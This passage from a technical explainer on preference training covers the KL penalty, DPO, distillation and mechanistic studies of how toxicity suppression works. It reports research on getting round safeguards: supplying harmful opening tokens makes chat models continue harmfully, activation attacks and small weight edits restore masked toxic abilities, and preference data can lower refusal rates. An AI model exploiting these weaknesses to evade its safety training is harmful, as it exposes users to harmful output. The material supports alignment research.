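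As with any softmax, the probability of "crap" stays above zero for every positive value of $\beta$. Because of the penalty, removing the word entirely would also slightly lower the best possible score on the objective, from 0.658 to 0.652 at a $\beta$ of 0.5.

So reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes an output rare but not impossible. If "crap" has a probability of about 0.02 percent, a product that completes this sentence a million times would still print it about 230 times. How often the word appears also depends on the context. In the example, training at a $\beta$ of 0.5 divides the odds of "crap" against "work" by 55, whatever those odds were before. Suppose a user has pasted in a long rant, and the reference model now gives "crap" a probability of 0.99 and "work" 0.01. With the same rewards, the best policy still writes "crap" 64 percent of the time at a $\beta$ of 0.5, or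 3 percent at a $\beta$ of 0.25.

Repeating the tuning strengthens its effect. In the version DeepSeekMath describes, the developer periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers and makes the current policy the new reference model. If the rewards stayed the same, two full rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.5 would give the same probabilities as one round at 0.25.

Korbak and colleagues compare this solution with a stricter target for a chatbot that must never swear. The target gives every answer containing a swear word a probability of zero and scales up the rest by the same factor. In the example, "rubbish", "work" and "fun" would get 0.31, 0.54 and 0.15. A network that ends in a softmax can only approximate this target, because a softmax can't output exactly zero. To reach zero, the developer has to discard unacceptable answers after the model writes them, which works only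 if a program can recognise them. A trained network may not reach the softer target exactly either, because there may be no setting of its weights that produces those probabilities.

### DPO: training on the preference pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to do without a separate reward model. Rearranged, it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

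Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

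Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the table above, where $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplied the probability of "work" by 1.98 and that of "crap" by 0.036. The logarithms of these factors are 0.68 and −3.32. Multiplying their difference by $\beta$ gives 2, which matches the gap between the two words' rewards.

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as supervised fine-tuning trains on fixed examples. It needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy generates no answers during training. Each update is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the two answers in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat existing methods at summarising and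 single-turn dialogue.

### When the preferred answer also becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to each other. Suppose "work" is the preferred word and "crap" the rejected one, and training lowers the probability of "work" from 0.37 to 0.10 and that of "crap" from 0.32 to 0.001. The implied reward gap is then 2.23, and the loss is lower than at the best policy in the table. But the model now writes "work" far less often, and the pair doesn't determine where the other 90 percent of the probability goes.

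*Unintentional Unalignment* uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability during such training. It does little harm if the probability goes to answers with a similar meaning, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". To test whether it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning, the researchers trained small models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

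This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which rewarding one word and penalising another left the remaining logits unchanged. That calculation changed the logits directly. In a real network, the update also changes the hidden state $h$, and it moves $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}}$, the difference between the two words' rows of weights in the last layer. The logit of any other word $z$ then changes in proportion to

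$$w_z \cdot (w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}})$$

"No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so their rows share much, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusing or denying, and the row for "Yes" may happen to point the same way. The squeezing effect can make the problem worse.

The same problem explains the loss of safety mentioned earlier. In that experiment, the researchers tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, although both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models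 to prefer one refusal to another.

After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, with similar drops on new prompts. The models had written all the answers themselves, so training on a model's own output does not prevent displacement.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers added up the hidden states along each answer, giving $H_w$ for the preferred answer and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and computed

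$$H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

A high score means the network represents the two answers similarly. In tests on general preference data, this score predicted which pairs would cause displacement, but counting differences in wording did not. The researchers then trained the chat models on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred answer also prevented refusal rates from falling, though it raised them less. Developers may find a few hundred pairs that each contrast a refusal with a harmful answer more useful than thousands that contrast two refusals.

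### The recipe in late 2026

Developers still use all three of InstructGPT's steps but have added others. Lambert's talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) traces the changes. In 2024, developers added more stages and began to use verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. In 2026, many developers began training several specialist models and merging them into one. A model may also go through many rounds of training. In each round, it writes new answers, a reward model or another language model judges them, and the developer uses the results to train it further with PPO, DPO or fine-tuning on the best answers.

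Verifiable rewards suit tasks with a definite test. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) lists checking the final answer in mathematics, running the code in programming, and checking stated constraints, such as a word limit, in instruction following. In such cases, a program is much harder to exploit than a reward model and takes little compute to run.

Reinforcement learning now takes up a large share of the computing used to train language models. Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) compares the processor hours developers spent on it with the hours they spent on pretraining. Reinforcement learning took about 5 percent as many hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, and more than 170 percent as many for Reflection's Beam, in October 2026. The comparison overstates the amount of calculation in reinforcement learning, because the processors spend much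 of that time generating answers, which uses them less fully.

Merging the specialists usually means distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced the version with several teachers. The student writes an answer, the program passes it to the specialist for that subject, and the specialist computes the probability it would have given to each token. The signal for a token is

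$$\ln \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \ln \pi_{\text{student}}$$

Comparing the student with a teacher model gives a separate score for every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole answer. If the student gives "crap" a probability of 0.32 and the teacher gives it 0.012, the word gets a reward of −3.3, while the harmless words around it get about zero if the two models agree on them. The student can also inherit the teacher's limits, since a student that matches this teacher perfectly still gives "crap" a probability of 0.012.

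Several developers have adopted the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its specialists with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning entirely with distillation. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student model that learned from seven specialists. Its last stage used neither verifiable rewards nor a KL penalty towards the reference model. Each prompt goes to a single specialist, so how well the student avoids insults when discussing code may depend on whether the coding specialist was trained to avoid them.

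Developers still use human feedback where no program can check the answer, which includes most judgements about tone, offence and harm, but people now supply less of it directly. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek's researchers write grading guidelines, and the model being trained grades the answers against them. Reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. DeepSeek no longer trains a reward model that outputs a single number. DeepSeek-V4 reports that the new method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

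People still have to decide what the guidelines should reward. The Korean company Upstage merged twelve specialist models into Solar Open 2 and compared it with a smaller version of DeepSeek-V4 in a blind test on 835 turns of Korean conversation. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Solar Open 2 did better on 44 percent of the turns and worse on 27 percent, and its lead was widest on alignment, honesty and safety. The company's explanation is that the right answer to such questions depends on culture, including which requests count as harmful under Korean norms.

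## What changes inside the network when unwanted words are suppressed?

The calculations so far show how training changes a word's probability, but not which parts of the network produce the change. Two models can give "crap" the same low probability for different reasons. One may have lost the weights that favoured the word. The other may still have those weights, with something else keeping them inactive, in which case an unusual prompt could reactivate them.

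### How a neuron promotes a word

For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. After the last layer, the list is the hidden state $h$ from which the network computes the logits. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a large set of units called neurons, each with two lists of weights: a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The MLP changes the residual stream $x$ as follows:

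$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $f$ is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative numbers close to zero. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the text so far, and the value vector determines what it adds to the stream.

A value vector can make particular words more likely. If $w_j$ is the row of last-layer weights for word $j$, the neuron adds roughly $m_i\,(w_j \cdot v_i)$ to that word's logit. Suppose $w_j \cdot v_i$ is 0.5 for "crap" and zero for the other three words in the earlier example. If the neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0, the logit of "crap" falls by 1 and its probability drops from 0.50 to 0.27. Training could lower the probability this way by changing the neuron's value vector, its key vector, or the residual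 stream that reaches it.

### The neurons behind swearing in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state, on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input was the residual stream of the last layer, averaged over each comment. It classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly.

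That accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because a classifier that labels every comment harmless also scores well if most comments are harmless. But the probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream, and the words whose last-layer rows lie closest to it are nearly all obscenities. Lee and colleagues then searched for the neurons whose value vectors were closest to this direction. One neuron in layer 19 promotes several swear words, "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

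To check that these vectors cause toxic output, the researchers subtracted them from the residual stream while the model was writing. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that reliably lead language models to produce toxic text. Subtracting the value vector of the layer 19 neuron lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. In one example, the model's top choice for the next word after "You are such a piece of" changed from a swear word to "work". Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly, from 21.7 to about 23.5.

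They then trained the model with DPO, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's most probable text, and the rejected one was text it wrote while they steered it towards toxicity with the probe. This produced 24,576 pairs without human judgement, and the model stopped improving after training on about 6,000 of them. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.3.

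Training barely changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared each set of weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and every result was above 0.99. The value vectors that promote swear words and their key vectors were still there, but these neurons activated less because the residual stream reached them in a slightly different state that matched their keys less well.

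The shift in the residual stream came from tiny changes to the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because of the function $f$. In GPT-2, $f$ turns a moderately negative input into a small negative output, such as −0.16 for an input of −1, so a nominally inactive neuron still adds a little of its value vector with the sign reversed. Thousands of these reversed changes add up to the shift that keeps the toxic neurons' activations low.

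Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. To check this, they made a small edit to the trained model's weights, with no further training, and its toxicity returned to the original level. They suspect that DPO's built-in KL penalty leads training to make many small changes that together are just enough to bypass this ability.

### A correction: most of the effect lies elsewhere

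On this account, DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a small number of toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim on four models. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, also worked on this one.

One experiment used activation patching, which measures how much of an effect comes from a chosen part of a network. It ran the original model with the activations of certain neurons set to their average values in the DPO-trained model, and left everything else unchanged. If the toxic neurons explain the effect of DPO, patching them alone should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

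The table gives average toxicity scores on the same 1,199 prompts. Yang and colleagues used a different classifier, Detoxify, so their scores are not comparable with those in the first study.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
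| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe accounted for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17 percent in Mistral, 3 percent in Llama and 2.5 percent in Gemma. Of these, the neurons that visibly promote toxic words accounted for 20 percent of the effect in GPT-2 and at most 2 percent in the other three models. Gemma had only three such neurons, and Llama had seven.

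The rest of the effect comes from small shifts in activation across the whole network. If $W$ is the probe's direction, a neuron with activation $m_i$ and value vector $v_i$ contributes $m_i\,(v_i \cdot W)$ to toxicity. Lowering the activation reduces this contribution if the value vector points towards toxicity, and raising it does so if the vector points away. The original activation can be positive or negative in either case, which gives the four groups in the table's last column. DPO slightly raises the activations of many neurons whose value vectors point away from toxicity, which can reduce swearing.

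After DPO training, between 52 and 58 percent of neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, so the fall in toxicity is the difference between two large and opposite changes. Patching the four groups copies only the helpful changes, which explains how it can reduce toxicity more than DPO itself, as it did in GPT-2 and Mistral.

Yang and colleagues chose the neurons for the four-group patch by whether their contribution to toxicity had fallen. In Llama, the groups contain about 239,000 neurons, more than half of the total, so copying that many helpful changes was almost bound to lower the toxicity score. The patch's success is good evidence that the reduction in toxicity is spread widely across neurons, but weaker evidence that the four groups are a natural way to divide it.

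A second experiment avoids this problem by using no information from the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55 percent of neurons whose value vectors were most strongly related to the probe's direction, and raised or lowered each neuron's activation by 1 percent, whichever should reduce toxicity. Without changing the weights, this edit reduced toxicity as much as DPO in Llama and more than DPO in the other three models. The edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real text, so the edit caused some loss of quality.

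Both studies treat toxicity as a single direction, which may be too simple. Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, each tied to a different set of offensive words, and found that many neurons pointed towards one direction and away from another. DPO could make such a neuron contribute less to one kind of offensive language and more to another.

The two accounts differ on which neurons matter, but both show that DPO reduced toxicity by shifting activations. In every model tested, it left the value vectors almost unchanged, including those that promote swear words. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked" and warn that a disturbance almost anywhere in the network could expose them. In the earlier experiment on Llama 2, changing the last layer alone removed toxic output, which also suggests that these abilities are only masked.

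### Where in the answer does the change fall?

The neuron studies used models that continue a piece of text. A chat model usually avoids harmful output by refusing, so its training might affect some parts of an answer much more than others.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two base models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the chat versions that Meta and Google had made from them. They collected 330 harmful requests and obtained a harmful answer to each from a copy of GPT-3.5 whose safety training had been undone. They then gave the base and chat versions of each model a request and the start of its harmful answer, and calculated the KL divergence between the two versions' probabilities for the next token. They repeated this at each position in the answer.

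The chat model's predictions diverged widely from the base model's over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were close to them after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The chat models' refusals were also uniform. Llama 2 Chat began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 97 percent with "I am unable". These openings can prevent most harmful answers even without fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent for Llama and from 85 to 1 percent for Gemma. The base models had learned in pretraining that people who write those words seldom go on to give the instructions.

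A model can therefore look safe after training that changes little except the opening of its answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if every later token keeps its old probability. But this protection is lost if something other than the model supplies the first token. Llama 2 Chat gave no harmful answers to the 330 requests when it generated the whole answer itself. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42 percent of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57 percent.

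### Why do the later tokens change so little?

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, contractors write refusals that decline from the first sentence, and nobody naturally writes an answer that begins with bomb-making instructions and then declines. In reinforcement learning, a policy that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes that text.

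Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on the gradient, which is small for any token the model already predicts well. After "I cannot", a base model can already predict the rest of the refusal fairly well, so most of the training signal comes from the opening words, which it predicts poorly.

It has been proved for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO that if the base model gives every later token in the training answers a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the contribution of those tokens to the gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This contribution stays small over a limited number of sufficiently small training steps, and the model's predictions at those positions stay close to the base model's.

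Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5 rather than nearly 1. At 0.5, the token's logit still receives half of the largest possible push, so the effect must be weaker than in the theorem. But much of the remaining probability belongs to other wordings of the same refusal, and moving probability between them changes the weights without making the model safer.

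Bach, Nguyen and colleagues had earlier proposed a different gradient explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025). An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that process it receive training signals from many positions. A late token affects few other predictions, and its signal has to pass through a longer context. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the KL divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later.

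To test whether this gap matters, Bach and colleagues looked for tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. They then lowered the logits of these tokens at every step as the chat model wrote. For answers started with four harmful tokens, this cut the share of harmful results from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. Scores on most general tests changed by less than two points. Pushing a model away from its base version throughout an answer can therefore make it safer, but this doesn't establish that weak gradients caused the original gap, because the same remedy could work if the cause were a lack of suitable training examples.

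### Training that reaches further into an answer

If the cause is missing examples, developers can write them. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. During training, they left out the start of the harmful answer half of the time and made it 1 to 100 tokens long the other half. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on these examples, together with ordinary requests answered by the original model to preserve its normal behaviour.

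The model diverged considerably more from the base model at later token positions. When given 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 4.5 percent of the time, down from 57 percent. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

Bach and colleagues' own remedy was to penalise, during training, the logits of tokens that the base model favours in harmful contexts. On Llama 2 Chat, this worked about as well as recovery examples. Newer models were harder to fix. When given a harmful opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 90 to 15 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 96 to 16 percent for Qwen 3, but only from 86 to 44 percent for Qwen 2.5.

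Changing the order of the training data can also help. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO to train three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, starting from versions without safety guardrails. They sorted the preference pairs from easy to hard. A pair was easy if the model's own answer to the prompt was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training ran in three stages of increasing difficulty, and after each stage the current policy became the new reference model.

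One measure of how far the effect reached was how much less probable each token of an unsafe answer became. Between tokens 20 and 100, ordinary DPO lowered the natural logarithm of the probability by 3.3 on average, and the staged method lowered it by 9.0. A typical token therefore became about 27 times less probable with ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less probable with the staged method.

The figure for ordinary DPO shows that the effect need not stop after a few tokens. Unlike fine-tuning on refusals, DPO penalises every token of the rejected answer, including late ones. Some of the staged method's advantage may come from letting the model move further from its starting point, since replacing the reference model has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. However, a rival method that used the same three-stage updates but shuffled the pairs within each stage was less safe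 on most of the tests. Kumar and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

Training a model to reason about safety before it answers can shift where its predictions change. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the conversation, then makes a decision. Training changed its predictions throughout the assessment and most of all around the decision, after which the trained and untrained versions converged. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes another method for reasoning models, the trained model diverged strongly from the base model throughout the answer on safety prompts but only slightly on general ones.

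Training a model to recover from harmful openings does not guarantee safety at every point in a long answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a Gemma 2 model trained this way on much longer harmful openings. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused to continue in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the test set, while the original model almost never refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can also turn harmful partway through an answer that began as a refusal, so they recommend training it to recover from any position.

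The same Gemma model, and others from several developers, still carried a clear internal signal that the text was harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, inserted them in the middle of an answer, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at that point. The probe separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. Probes on the last ordinary token did clearly worse. A program that stopped the answer whenever the probe detected harm blocked nearly all the harmful continuations, even after 2,500 tokens. During normal generation, the signal had too little influence on the next word to produce a refusal.

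### Erasing the representation itself

DPO may leave in place the parts of the network that produce toxic text. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) propose a method called REPO that tries to remove them. Like DPO, REPO uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of each prompt, but it trains on the network's hidden states instead of the probabilities of the continuations.

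REPO adds a small second network, the discriminator, which reads the hidden state at each token in the last layer and guesses whether the token comes from a toxic or a non-toxic continuation. The discriminator learns to guess well, while the language model learns to make it fail. The language model's training minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{disc}}$$

where $L_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's loss, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the average KL divergence from the original model on non-toxic text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The minus sign rewards the language model for raising the discriminator's loss. The first term stops it from doing so by ruining all its hidden states at once.

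The logits depend only on the final hidden state. If that state is the same partway through an insult as partway through a polite continuation, the next-word probabilities are also the same, and the model no longer tends to continue the insult.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2 and the 2-billion-weight Gemma base model on Lee and colleagues' pairs. The table gives average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, first with ordinary prompts and then after an attack that searches for extra text to make the network's internal state resemble the original model's.

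| Model | Training | Ordinary prompts | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | None | 0.513 | — |
| GPT-2 Medium | DPO | 0.224 | 0.660 |
| GPT-2 Medium | REPO | 0.206 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 0.486 | — |
| Gemma 2B | DPO | 0.244 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 2B | REPO | 0.215 | 0.217 |

With ordinary prompts, REPO is only slightly better than DPO. Under attack, it is much better on GPT-2, where the DPO-trained model became more toxic than the original model was with ordinary prompts. On Gemma, the attack barely affected either method. REPO did little harm to general ability. Gemma scored 42.2 percent on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 41.8 percent before training, and the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 model rose from 28.0 to 28.2.

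REPO made larger changes to the weights than DPO did. In one example that the researchers examined layer by layer, REPO changed the hidden states mainly in the later layers and at the toxic words themselves, while DPO's changes were smaller and more scattered. Across all the toxic examples, both methods had the largest effect on the activations of neurons whose value vectors pointed strongly towards or strongly away from toxicity. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that both kinds of neuron matter. REPO changed the neurons that promote toxic words far more than DPO did.

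The precision depends on judging every token separately. When the researchers averaged the hidden states over short stretches of text before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread to neighbouring harmless words, and the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability got worse.

The word "erasure" still overstates the result. A toxicity score of about 0.2 remains, and fine-tuning the models on ten toxic examples restored some of the lost toxicity. The method also removes only what its discriminator can detect. The smallest GPT-2 model's score fell from 0.512 to 0.240 with a linear probe as the discriminator, and to 0.191 with a slightly more complex two-layer one. A more powerful discriminator might find traces that both missed. Complete erasure could also make a network worse at recognising abuse, because its hidden states would no longer distinguish toxic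 from harmless text. The kind of probe that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used to stop harmful answers would then have less to detect.

### How far results from small models carry over

All the work on neurons and erasure used models with at most 8 billion weights, and much of it used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. These experiments require access to a model's weights and activations, which the leading commercial developers do not release. Most of the experiments trained a base model with a single round of DPO on artificial pairs about swearing, whereas commercial models go through many rounds of training on many subjects, often with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to produce similar scattered shifts but did not test this.

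Early evidence suggests that explanations and remedies can depend on the model. Toxic neurons explained almost a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but about 3 percent in Llama. Kumar and colleagues compared their staged training with ordinary DPO on Qwen 3 models of three sizes, with one training run for each. Staged training lowered the rate of harmful answers more than DPO did, and the gap grew with model size, from 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion weights to 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion.

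## How much do these methods reduce unwanted outputs?

In the experiments on small models, DPO cut toxicity scores by about half or more, using only training pairs that contrasted toxic text with harmless text. Developers train assistants on much broader preferences, including helpfulness, accuracy and politeness, and there is weaker evidence that this training reduces toxicity.

### InstructGPT's toxicity test

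In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested three models with 175 billion weights each: the original GPT-3, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the finished InstructGPT. Each model continued 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, once with an instruction to be safe and respectful and once without. Perspective API scored the continuations, and labelers rated them for toxicity, how well they followed from the prompt, and overall preference. The researchers used a larger share of highly toxic prompts than the standard test does, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the models.

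When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it was no less toxic than GPT-3. Labelers' ratings and automatic scores both showed this pattern. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

This pattern follows from training on labels that put helpfulness first. The model learns to follow instructions, whether they request respectful text or abuse. A developer can use this to get more respectful text by asking for it in the system prompt, but the same training makes the model better at writing insults for a user who wants them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models' tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps their greatest limitation.

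The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic of the three, but labelers liked its output least and it continued the prompts worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text. A model that wrote nothing would get a perfect toxicity score, so a low score is an improvement only if the text is still worth reading.

The researchers also looked for harm in answers to ordinary customer prompts. They first asked labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. Labelers instead noted whether each answer contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. These problems were too rare to show a significant difference between the models, but labelers found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate for a customer assistant.

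InstructGPT showed no improvement on bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a way that can reveal a stereotype, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the two. If $p$ is the first sentence's share of the combined probability, the score is the entropy

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A model with no preference has a $p$ of 0.5 and scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model with a $p$ of 0.9 scores 0.47, which counts as more biased. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, so there is no sign here that human feedback reduced bias. The respectful instruction made InstructGPT score as more biased. However, entropy falls whichever sentence the model prefers, so a model that strongly favours the unstereotyped sentence also scores as biased. Ouyang and colleagues found that the instruction seemed to make the model more certain of its choices whether or not they were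 stereotypical, so the lower score is poor evidence that asking for respect makes a model prejudiced.

### General preferences, one stage at a time

InstructGPT's results don't establish what each stage of training does. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured four base models with 1.4 to 7 billion weights before and after each stage. They used about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers instead of demonstrations, then trained one copy of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO.

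| Measure | Effect of each stage | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Fine-tuning raised it slightly, then PPO or DPO lowered it | Negligible |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Mostly from fine-tuning | Up 150% |
| Immoral actions the model failed to call wrong | Both stages lowered it | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO, or 40.3% with DPO |
| Accuracy on a test of common falsehoods | Mostly from fine-tuning | Down 25% |
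| Private details revealed | Mostly from PPO or DPO | Up 12% |

The net effect on toxicity was negligible in every test. Each model wrote five continuations for each of about 1,200 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and the researchers averaged each prompt's worst toxicity score. They repeated the test with non-toxic prompts and with a system prompt that encouraged rudeness.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the data. Perspective API rated 5.7 percent of the preferred answers as toxic, compared with 8.6 percent of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers therefore taught the models to write some toxic text. PPO and DPO then discouraged toxic text, because the rejected answer was usually more toxic, but the difference was small. In one pair, the user asks which words are bad to say, and the preferred answer starts to list them. That answer would probably satisfy the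 user, but it still teaches the model to write the words.

Preference training thus seems to reduce toxicity only to the extent that the preferred and rejected answers differ in toxicity. In the DPO experiments that halved toxicity scores, the answers differed only in toxicity, whereas most pairs in Anthropic's general-purpose data differ mainly in other ways. The effect of the fine-tuning stage also depends on its data. Training on Solaiman and Dennison's 80 carefully written answers lowered toxicity, while training on the 100,000 preferred answers here raised it slightly.

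Li and colleagues tested for bias by asking the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups of people. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40 percent to over 80 percent. The researchers suggest that general preference data, especially the helpfulness part, rewards agreeing with the user.

The ethics test asked whether each of 983 described actions was wrong. Only the scores on this test clearly improved, but all 983 actions were wrong, so "yes" was always the right answer, whereas in the bias test it was always the bad answer. The models did better on the ethics test and worse on the bias test, as would be expected if they had simply become more inclined to say yes. Adding innocent actions to the ethics test would have shown whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

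The privacy result resembles InstructGPT's tendency to follow instructions. The prompt contained people's phone numbers or other personal details, an emphatic statement that they were private, and then a request for one of them. Preference training made the models more likely to comply with that final request.

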